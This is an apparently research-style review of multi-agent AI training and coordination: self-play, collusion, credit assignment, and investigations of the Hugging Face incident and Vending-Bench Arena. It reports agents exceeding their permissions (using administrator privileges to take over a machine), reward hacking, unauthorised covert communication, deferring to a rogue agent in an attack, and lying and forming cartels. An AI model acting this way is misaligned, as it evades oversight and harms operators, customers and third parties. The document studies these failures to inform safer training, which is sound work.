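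Some of the behaviour resembled diffusion of responsibility. As teams sharing the budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. But some failures came from the software around the models. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its context in time. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded. The success rate was 46% when the runs were just repeated and 47% when one agent was put in charge of placing the order, so appointing a lead does not always help.

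Letting agents message each other could even make results worse. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents met 81% of urgent needs when they could not message each other and about 70% when they could. Giving every agent better instructions raised the messaging teams to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. This suggests that these models could coordinate well but did not do so by default.

### Whether safety composes

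William Anderson claims that safety properties often fail to compose, meaning that a group can lack a property that each of its members has. One reason is that a violation becomes more likely as the group grows. If each agent breaks a rule 7% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 16 agents breaks it is 69%. A developer might tolerate a 7% rate in one agent, but in a group with a shared record, a single violation can reach every agent.

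*Aligning AI Teams* supports the claim most directly, because it compares the same model on the same task, alone and in a team, and most of the teams made less safe choices. The gaps between working alone and in a team varied widely, which fits "often" better than "always". *Worse Together* is weaker support because it measures how well agents serve their users more than how safely they behave, and its coordinator had information that no single team member had.

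Vaid's experiments support a narrower version. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated in teams, but one sentence about grading made them cheat alone as well. Their good behaviour was fragile before they had any teammates, so it may not count as a safety property. The problem is worse in the Hugging Face incident, because many of the agents were trying to cheat before they met. *Mind Viruses* corrupted one agent on purpose, so the group never consisted only of safe agents. It tests whether a group can withstand one bad member, which is a stronger requirement than composition.

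Claude Opus 5.5 is the best counterexample, since it followed the rule even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid tested it only with prepared records, not in a network of live agents.

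## Self-play: what a model learns from playing against copies of itself

If models go wrong when they talk to each other because they have practised only on human-facing turns, an obvious remedy is to let them practise on each other. In self-play, a model learns from games or conversations with copies of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo both improved this way. The self-conversations of Claude and GPT-5.2 did not change the models' weights, whereas self-play updates the weights using a reward after each game.

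### Where the contexts come from

Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, preference training maximises

$$J_{\text{pref}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where the prompts $x$ come from a fixed dataset $D$. Self-play maximises

$$J_{\text{self}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{G \sim \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi \times \pi' \mid G}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad \pi' = \text{a current copy of } \pi$$

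Here $G$ is a game from a collection $\mathcal{G}$, $\tau$ is the record of one complete game between the model $\pi$ and its partner $\pi'$, and $R$ is the model's result.

In self-play, the dataset supplies only the rules and the opening position, and the two copies produce everything after that, whereas in preference training the dataset supplies the whole context. If the copies fall into a strange pattern, it happens during training, so the reward can penalize it. The argument about gain assumes that training never scores what happens to a tendency over successive replies between models. In principle, that assumption doesn't hold for self-play.

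The partner has its own symbol because many of these games are zero-sum. The two players' results always add up to zero, so training can't increase their sum. Instead, each update improves one player's result while treating the other as fixed, and then the improved model plays both sides.

### One round of training

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a bargaining game.

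1. Software picks a game and sets up the opening position.
2. The model plays both sides in turn. A system prompt gives its role, and it writes out its reasoning and then a move. Software extracts the move and updates the game.
3. At the end, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. A draw gives both players 0.
4. Software subtracts the recent average result for that game and role. If the first player in noughts and crosses has averaged 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3.
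5. The training algorithm makes all of a player's replies in that game more likely if the adjusted result is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
6. The updated model plays both sides in the next round.

Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5 after 400 rounds of self-play, although the training contained no such questions. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7. Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained just 2 points from self-play.

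The copies also made better training partners than a fixed opponent. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found Gemini's weaknesses. In self-play, the model won only 51 or 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 rounds earlier, so it kept facing opponents of similar strength.

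Step 4 was essential. Without it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, leaving only bare moves. These empty replies came up constantly in training, but the reward depended only on who won. Self-play therefore does not prevent degeneration unless something in the training discourages it. These games are also weak evidence about conversation, because the software passes on each player's move but not its reasoning, so habits of wording have little chance to build up between the players.

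### What the game leaves out

Self-play can also train a model to resist manipulation. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to disguise its intent, the defender answers, and a judge model labels the result. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

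A short proof supports the design. Suppose refusing always scores 0 for the defender, and the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender's average score is then at least 0, because it could always refuse. If some prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker would do better by sending it, so no such prompt exists. The guarantee depends on the judge scoring accurately, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

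Self-play halved the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to one set of disguised requests, from 74% to 37%. Training the model to defend against a fixed set of attacks reduced the rate only to about 50%.

Training for safety in this game could make the model's ordinary answers worse. Without further precautions, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary instructions, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in examples of the model's own earlier answers brought it to 38.1%. Training on fixed attacks caused almost the same fall, and a version of self-play without private reasoning caused none, so the problem was not specific to self-play. But the game did not reward good answers to ordinary requests, so protecting them required an extra training signal.

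*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained an attacking model with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, then used the model's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The company calls this self-play, though the attacker faces several different defending models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding defenders with different strengths made it look for each one's weaknesses.

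### Self-play in conversation

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the closed loop by training a model on whole conversations with itself. The main setting was SOTOPIA, a collection of social situations in which two characters, such as a buyer and a seller, have different goals. The same 7-billion-parameter model wrote both characters' messages, up to five turns each. GPT-5 then scored each character on seven criteria, including whether it achieved its goal and how the relationship fared.

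The trained model did better than the original when the two talked to each other, particularly at seeking compromises. In one conversation, a character who wanted fried chicken promised a health-conscious friend that they would go to a salad bar the next day. GPT-5 judged both the training and the tests, so part of the improvement may reflect what GPT-5 tends to rate highly.

Jiang and colleagues report that training collapsed easily without safeguards. Each character received one score at the end, so a bad message could earn credit if the conversation ended well. Small models repeated their instructions, mixed languages or copied other players. To prevent this, the researchers started from good example conversations, had GPT-5 check every message, and gave no reward for messages that failed. They also stopped training early when too many messages failed.

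This is the most direct evidence on whether self-play answers the argument about gain, and it supports only a partial yes. Self-play exposed the model to conversations it had created itself, but the final reward was not enough to keep those conversations sound, and an outside judge had to score individual turns.

No published study appears to have compared a model's free conversations with a copy of itself before and after self-play. The conversations in SOTOPIA last at most ten messages and always have goals, whereas Claude's drift into spiritual bliss usually took longer and mostly happened without a task. A free conversation also has no winner, so to train on one, developers would have to decide for themselves what makes 30 turns of aimless talk good or bad.

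### Conventions that only copies share

Self-play gives the model an unusual partner, one that has had exactly the same training. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which copies can learn to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which works well between them but confuses any other partner.

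Researchers call the ability to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner, without practising together first, zero-shot coordination. To measure it, they train several agents separately and then swap partners. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of agents 1 and 2 as

$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big]$$

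The superscript is the role an agent plays, and $J$ is the pair's average joint score. Each agent takes each role once. If agents score much higher with copies of themselves than in cross-play, they rely on private conventions.

A small game shows why self-play produces such a gap. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Together they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by leaving a light on or off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall that blocks his view.

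| How the agents play | Score with a copy | Average score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Half use "on" for cat, half use "on" for dog | 10 | 0 |
| All remove the wall | 5 | 5 |

Self-play favours signalling with the light, because a copy always understands the signal. With strangers, using the light scores better than removing the wall only if more than three-quarters of them use the same code.

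Frontier language models already have this problem. Gemini 3 Pro chose light on to mean cat, GPT-5.2 chose it to mean dog, and each described its choice as natural. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but after being told this it did so only 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Self-play would probably teach copies a shared code for this game, but it would not favor a code that another company's model understands.

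Conventions can change the meanings of words too. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which small language models played referential games, where one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out. During training, the meanings of some words shifted. The paper also includes a theorem that developers cannot restrain such drift without giving up some expected reward. If that holds for conversational self-play, keeping the models' exchanges readable to people will lower the expected reward.

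Self-play also gives an agent no practice with people. The cooking game Overcooked, in which two players prepare and serve soup together, is a common test of cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well with each other but much worse with a program that imitated a human player. Developers who replaced human-facing training with self-play would therefore risk producing models that work well with each other but poorly with people.

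### Remedies for private conventions

Other-play changes the self-play objective so that agents no longer benefit from arbitrary codes. During training, it randomly relabels equivalent parts of the game for one partner. If "on" and "off" might be swapped in the animal game, signaling with the light scores 0 on average and removing the wall scores 5, so the agent learns to remove the wall. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that Hanabi agents trained this way played better with unfamiliar agents and could play with people.

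Other-play works almost as well when partners are trained with differently programmed versions of it. Wolski and colleagues tested 11 versions in another cooperative game, Yokai, and agents scored 4.85 on average with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from their own. But other-play was designed for games where someone can tell the algorithm which parts are equivalent. A card game has a short list of these equivalences, but nobody has such a list for English.

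Training can also encourage agents to keep their choices random for longer. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that this almost closed the gap in Hanabi and Overcooked. In Yokai, however, agents trained with enough randomness for all of them to converge on one strategy played extremely badly.

Training with a varied population of partners has the best evidence from tests with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained several agents by self-play and saved earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these agents, including the earlier versions. When paired with unfamiliar agents or with people, the new agent scored significantly higher than one trained by self-play alone, and people preferred playing with it.

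The agents in the population need to have different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked in which onion soup is the efficient choice, so every agent in the population makes it, even though the agents vary in skill and habits. An agent trained with this population ruins the soup when its human partner prefers tomatoes. *PopGen* (2026) tries to address this by generating partners whose behaviour differs in ways that people can recognise.

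All of these results come from agents that play games with a fixed set of moves. Hayler and colleagues tried a simpler method with language models. They added a short rule to the prompt against relying on any code that the agent could swap for an equivalent one. With this rule, models consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it also made models too cautious in games where the players needed to develop a convention during play.

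### Greed, exploitation and collusion

Most real dealings between agents are not zero-sum, and both sides can gain by cooperating. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies such situations, including a game in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, every coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the players can find out who values them more only by talking. They do best together by giving all the coins to that player, which earns each of them an average of 50 points per round.

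Ordinary self-play, with each copy rewarded for its own points, made every model greedy in this game and in two others, including a disguised prisoner's dilemma. The models honestly told each other what they had, then both claimed all the coins and earned 27.5 points each. Several models had been fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma before this training and stopped cooperating because of it.

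Rewarding both copies for their combined points fixed this, but only between copies.

| Players in the coin game | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward with combined reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined reward with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

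The last two rows show a more promising remedy. An advantage, written $A$, measures how much better things turned out after an action than they do on average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the player's own advantage $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner's advantage $A^2_t$:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the new term and $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight. The sum measures how well the player has done so far. Suppose $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5 and sharing takes 0.5 from the player and gives the partner 1. If the sum is 2, sharing counts as −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so training encourages it. If the sum is −2, sharing counts as −1.5, so training discourages it. The model learns to cooperate with partners who treat it well and to stop when they don't.

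The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still turned greedy, and when Piche and colleagues used the same settings on an OLMo model, all three runs broke down into malformed text. They also trained models against earlier versions of themselves, a simple kind of varied population. This helped in one of the three games, but variety alone was not enough, since every run without the new term turned greedy.

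Competition can also teach deception. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The small model sometimes lied about the rules to get more coins, and the large model accepted the lies. When the fixed opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner could not exploit it and became cooperative. That training protects the model that receives it but does not stop other models from learning to exploit weaker partners.

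In the party game Werewolf, some players secretly belong to a team of werewolves and try to avoid being voted out. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to play every role and rewarded every player on the winning team. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Surviving werewolves had hidden their identity in 59% of cases and covered for each other in 41%, compared with 35% and 32% for those voted out. Both tactics were therefore associated with survival, but these figures don't measure how much training increased their use. Lying is also part of the game, and nobody has tested whether a model trained this way lies more in other situations.

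Of these experiments, Werewolf comes closest to collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of someone outside their group. A shared reward encourages collusion whenever it ignores that person's interests. If developers trained two shopkeeping agents to maximise their combined profit, the best strategy would be to fix prices, which Anthropic's agents did even when each was pursuing its own profit. Including the customers' interests in the reward might help, but none of these studies tested it. Varying the partners would not address the problem, because the person harmed is not one of the players.

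### AI feedback and debate training

Developers have for years used models on both sides of training in a limited way, through AI feedback, in which a model instead of a person judges the replies. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, has a model compare replies against written principles. In the formula for preference training, this changes the source of $r$ but not the dataset $D$, and *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) notes that the prompts for language models still come predominantly from human users. AI feedback therefore does almost nothing to cover conversations between models. It could even strengthen a shared bias if the judge favors warm replies as much as the model it is judging does.

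*Language Self-Play* has the model write the prompts too. One copy sets tasks, another solves them, and both learn from the result. This replaces $D$ with the model's own output, but each exchange ends after one task and its solutions, so training would still not score slow drift.

Debate training covers more because each copy responds to the other's arguments as input, and the reward depends on the exchange. The two copies argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges reached more accurate verdicts after such training.

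Training a model to win debates should also work against a tendency that Ko and Geiping observed. Models in their debates, which had no judge or reward, drifted into agreement, and a model trained to win would lose points for that. But it learns this only when it has an assigned side, an opponent and a judge who ends the debate after a few turns. Two copies thanking each other for a pleasant conversation have none of these. Whether the lesson would carry over is an open question, which a developer with a debate-trained model could test in an afternoon.

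## Training on conversations and joint work between AIs

Self-play lets copies of a model create their own training situations, but a free conversation has no winner to reward. A more direct remedy starts from transcripts of models talking or working together. Developers find where a transcript went wrong, decide what a better reply would have been, and train the model on that reply.

### Retraining on the states that loops reach

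The idea comes from imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who stated the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound for programs that stray from what their teacher showed them, also proposed a fix called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The program acts, and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The program then trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones, and the process repeats. In a racing game, the program still fell off the track when trained on more recordings of good driving, but it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of DAgger.

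For conversations between models, the procedure might look like this:

1. Choose a partner, a task (or none), a system prompt and a length. Connect the models and save the transcript.
2. Have people or AI judges pick out the transcripts that ended badly and look for a point where a different reply could have saved them.
3. Write a better reply for that point, or sample several and keep the one that leads to the best continuations.
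4. Add these replies to those from earlier rounds and retrain the model on the whole set.
5. Connect the retrained model again, because it will now reach different states.

For example, when one copy of GPT-5.2 objected that it had no job to describe, the other would have done better to agree that there was nothing to plan, and stop. Step 5 is necessary because a loop that leaves one attractor state may settle in another, as Claude's conversations did when emoji and endless goodbyes replaced bliss.

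DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting programs has extra error that grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the programs can fit the teacher's labels and the teacher can recover from mistakes. This procedure lacks that guarantee. An open conversation has no teacher with a correct answer, and judges may disagree about the right reply to 20 turns of mutual thanks. Retraining a model that talks to its own copies also changes both sides of the conversation, whereas a road stays the same when the driver improves. A developer could hold the partner fixed for a few rounds, but the model would then be practising with an outdated partner.

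### Finding the turn to change

Step 2 is hard when every turn looks acceptable and only the whole conversation is bad. Reinforcement learning calls this the credit assignment problem. One approach is to ask how each message changed the prospects of the conversation. Let $V(s_t)$ be the average final score of conversations that continue from the transcript $s_t$ after turn $t$. The credit for that turn is

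$$A_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

These credits add up to the difference between the final score and the score expected at the start. The table gives an invented example from the end of a joint task. A conversation scores 1 if it ends well and 0 if it doesn't.

| Message | Score when judged alone | Chance of ending well afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivers the finished plan | 0.9 | 0.80 | |
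| B thanks A and praises the plan | 0.9 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| A thanks B for the kind words | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.21 |
| B reflects on how well they work together | 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| A agrees and adds an emoji | 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

A judge who rates messages one at a time sees nothing wrong here. The credits show that thanking someone once does little harm and that most of the damage comes from replying to the thanks.

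Measuring the chances in the third column takes a lot of computation. Running eight continuations after every turn of a 30-turn conversation produces 3,480 extra turns, enough to fill 116 more conversations of that length. With eight continuations, an estimate near 50% still has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a drop of 20 points could easily be noise. Developers can instead train a second network to predict the outcome from a partial transcript, which pools evidence from many conversations but adds that network's errors. CollabLLM's look-ahead of up to three turns takes less computation, but most of the drift in self-conversations took longer than that to appear.

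Sometimes no single turn causes a large deviation. If each of 30 replies multiplies a deviation by 1.15, it grows from 1% to 66%, and every reply contributes equally. But replacing any one of them with a reply that halves the deviation brings the final figure down to 29%. So training does not always need to locate the cause, and it may be enough to find a turn where a correction is easy, such as when the task is finished.

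### Rewarding turns or rewarding transcripts

The simplest alternative is to give every turn in a transcript the same reward, based on how the conversation ended. This captures slow drift, since a conversation that ends in 20 goodbyes gets a low score. The signal is noisy, because one bad turn also lowers the reward for 29 harmless ones. It can also reward bad conduct that leads to a good result. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues had to check every message separately in the self-play experiment with social situations.

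OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives examples from the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. It found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy and submitted the original code. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface did not allow. It found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time from there. Both agents got a positive reward, which made such methods more likely in future.

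Part of OpenAI's response, according to its account of the road ahead, is to extend graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as the result. These graders reward agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. This addresses impossible tasks, which drove many agents to the message board because giving up had earned nothing.

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that adding another grader is enough. He argues that as long as the bad behaviour still helps an agent earn reward, training will favour subtler versions that the grader misses. This objection is strongest when the task reward remains large and the grader is weak. It applies less to rewarding an agent for stopping and admitting that it can't complete a task, because the agent then has another way to score well.

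### Credit within a group

When several agents share a task, the reward also has to be divided among them. Giving everyone the group's result is simple, but an agent that did nothing then earns as much as one that did all the work. A common alternative is to reward each agent for the difference it made:

$$R_i = R(\text{group}) - R(\text{group without agent } i)$$

If a team scores 0.8 and would have scored 0.7 without a particular agent, that agent gets a credit of 0.1. To measure this, a developer has to rerun the task without each agent in turn. The formula can give too little credit to agents that duplicate each other's work. If two agents both find the only bug, removing just one of them wouldn't lower the team's score, so both get zero credit.

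A judge could estimate each agent's contribution from the transcript instead. Anderson warns that this would reward agents for looking useful. They might claim credit for others' work, or hide their own methods to stop others from taking credit. In automated research, where every agent can see the others' changes to the code, hiding a method would also make the work harder for people to check.

The same choice arises with subagents, model instances that take their task from another instance. A commenter on *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* notes that some published systems, such as WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO, appear to reward subagents for the result of the agent directing them, while Kimi's PARL does not. In the first arrangement, subagents tend to be rewarded for following messages from another agent. The commenter suggests that agents trained to treat instructions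 in their environment as a guide to reward might follow them even when doing so lowers their own score. This would not require training on a group reward, but it assumes that OpenAI rewards subagent behaviour somewhere in training, which the commenter calls a big assumption.

### Counting the groups

Suppose a developer has found a good way to assign credit. It still has to decide which models to connect. With $n$ models, the number of different groups of size $k$, allowing several copies of the same model, is

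$$\binom{n+k-1}{k}$$

For seven models this gives:

| Agents in the group | Possible groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 84 |
| 5 | 462 |
| 10 | 8,008 |

Of the 28 pairs, 21 are of different models and 7 are of two copies of the same model. If one member of a group of three directs the other two, there are 196 arrangements instead of 84, because it matters which model is in charge.

Each group can also behave differently in different conditions. Ten tasks, five system prompts and three conversation lengths make 150 combinations. Across all the pairs and groups of three, that is 16,800 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 336,000 conversations. Replacing one of the seven models with a new version would make the results for 7 of the pairs and 28 of the groups of three out of date.

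A developer trains only its own model, so it needs only the groups that include that model, which are the same 7 pairs and 28 groups of three. That leaves 105,000 conversations, which seems manageable given that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on a single cybersecurity test. Large groups and the range of tasks are bigger problems. Ten tasks are a tiny sample of what people will ask agents to do, and in earlier experiments the instructions and shared software often mattered more than which models took part.

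### One disposition for many partners

People who expect character to carry over reply that preference training produces assistants that handle new questions sensibly, even though it does not cover every question a person might ask. In the same way, they argue, training on a modest number of groups could teach a general disposition that works with any partner.

Suppose no other language model multiplies a certain deviation by more than 1.3 per reply. Under the gain model, a language model with a gain below 0.77 will then keep that deviation from growing in any pair, including pairs with models that do not exist yet. Larger groups require a lower gain. A model that takes turns with two others whose gains are 1.3 needs a gain below 0.59, and with nine of them it needs one below 0.1. A single well-trained model could therefore probably stabilize a conversation with one partner, but not with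 many.

A low gain for praise also doesn't show that the gain for planning or cheating is low. A disposition to end pointless exchanges is more general, since it limits every tendency at once. With a gain of 1.15, a deviation of 1% reaches only 2.7% after seven turns, which is about when copies of Claude Opus 4 stopped if they could. This works only if the software lets the models stop. Two models that are disposed to stop but must keep answering will exchange farewells, as Claude Mythos Preview did. The disposition can also cause problems with people, since the same model tends to wind down ordinary chats before the user is ready.

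Training could also teach models to report a peer's misconduct. It could use a small set of staged cases in which a partner cheats, leaks data or proposes something harmful, and reward the model for telling a person. Existing models sometimes do something similar. Researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) say that when cheating spread among Google DeepMind's mathematics agents, other agents later challenged it without outside intervention. The agents had a tool for submitting "bugs or grievances", but nobody was actively monitoring it.

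The Hugging Face incident is much less encouraging. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting people, but none of those agents did. One reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another that there was no user to notify. Neither looked for another way to reach someone. An agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board, where the other agents were running the attack.

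A reporting channel might therefore have helped as much as a stronger disposition to report. Agents with that disposition would also need good judgement. If the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment had reported each other to a person instead of retaliating, they would have wrongly alleged deliberate sabotage, but they would have done far less damage.

A developer can test whether a disposition is general by keeping some partner models out of training. For example, it could train its model with four of the other six models and test it with the remaining two. Good results with those two would support the reply to the coverage problem, at least for similar models.

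### OpenAI's agents and the habit of collaborating

OpenAI's experience shows that training with other agents can generalise widely, in this case to behaviour the company did not want. OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool. In some training tasks, a model can start a few subagents, divide the work among them and exchange information. In most other tasks, OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated.

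OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a way to communicate. Typically, one agent left a note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent found it, inferred that other agents were present, and wrote back. OpenAI illustrates this with a web address containing a message that offers the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. On May 12, an agent that could not reach a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

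OpenAI believes this behaviour arose "due to generalization from training with the multi-agent collaboration tool", in which working with others is beneficial. The reward then strengthened the behaviour. During one training run for the research model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

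So OpenAI had been training on contact between AIs without intending to. The agents met, some of them benefited, and the reward depended only on whether they had completed their tasks. This resembles retraining on loop states without the search for bad transcripts. OpenAI also had a chance to catch the problem early. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack began, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the board meant.

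Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents. In its published explanation, OpenAI attributes the agents' improvised communication to multi-agent training but does not say the same of their deference. In its summary of the incident, the company lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as a separate problem and says that agents did not consistently distrust the goals they received. The closest support for Anderson's version is in METR's report, where one researcher noted that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

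The deference is well documented. One agent on the board, which called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix, sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their chance of success. One promised to crash its target program as an experiment because it reasoned that it should "obey collective", but it later tried to postpone the crash by two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise because the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent then reasoned that fairness and the value to the others outweighed its remaining chances, and it apparently went ahead.

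But deference was probably not the main reason agents joined the attack. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven were labelled as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check these labels closely, but the labels suggest that most agents expected to benefit, and that training them to be less obedient would have removed only part of the problem.

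### Vending-Bench Arena

Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced training to make Claude resistant to adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to business-specific training. It left both out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

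The disappearance is good evidence that something in the omitted training mattered, although new versions of Claude also differ in other ways. Because both parts were omitted together, the result doesn't show whether practice against hostile agents would have produced cartels without the business training. The two parts could easily have worked together, since an agent that has learned to expect exploitation and to maximise profit has two reasons to treat its rivals harshly.

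Lying to a supplier or refusing a customer's refund, as agents did in the Arena, is also different from resisting manipulation. An agent resists manipulation by rejecting false claims and bad deals, whereas these agents imposed such deals on others. A reward based on money does not separate the two, because a seller ends up with more money whether it avoids a fraud or commits one. Piche and colleagues found a similar problem in bargaining games, where ordinary self-play taught models to claim everything for themselves.

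### A failed remedy or a badly chosen target

In both cases, training on interactions between AIs changed how models treated other agents well beyond the situations the developers had in mind, so neither case shows that such training cannot work. But it taught the models something wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's agents had practised with partners that shared their task, so they had little reason to learn that a helpful message might come from an agent with no right to give orders. Claude had practised against opponents, and its profit did not depend on how it treated customers.

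Anthropic's case could count as one successful round of the procedure, since the company connected its models, found bad behaviour, changed the training and ran the test again. But the comparison is incomplete because it leaves out whether Opus 4.8 became easier to cheat once the resistance training was removed.

The remedy's broad side effects are still a problem. If a few kinds of training task can teach a model to collaborate everywhere, developers cannot assume that a disposition will stay where they want it. In the two cases, it is also hard to correct one error without making the other worse. OpenAI says it is now building training environments that teach models to "distrust unauthorized instructions", which sounds related to the resistance training that Anthropic dropped. Anderson adds that an agent trained to resist others may hold on to its current goal so firmly that the agent becomes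 harder for people to correct.

This problem may be avoidable if distrust depends on the sender's authority, as the word "unauthorized" implies. An agent would obey its user and the agent directing it, cooperate with peers on a shared task, and treat any other instruction as a claim to check. Because this rule is conditional, the training examples would have to include both legitimate orders to follow and similar-looking ones to ignore.

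The agents on the message board partly solved this problem themselves. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the agent that had claimed a given name, but not that this agent had any authority to approve an attack. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

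### What laboratories do now

Both companies' published guidelines already contain a version of the conditional rule. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude's principals, the parties whose instructions it should act on, can include other AI agents. It asks Claude to treat instructions from agents that are not its principals as information. It also asks Claude to treat the agents it works alongside roughly as it would treat colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith but also some caution, and to refuse to join in illicit behaviour.

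The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec gave no authority by default to instructions in quoted text or tool output. The agents read the message board by querying a package server, so the message "GO" was tool output and had no authority under that rule. OpenAI withheld some details of the research model's training from METR's published account, so it is hard to judge whether the model had learned the rule and ignored it or had never learned it properly.

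A year after Epoch AI forecast that laboratories would train models to coordinate, OpenAI described such training as part of making its frontier models. Epoch AI's reasons were mostly about performance. Anthropic's multi-agent research system had beaten a single Claude Opus 4 by 90% on an internal test, though it used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent. Training could also stop models from starting 50 agents for a simple job.

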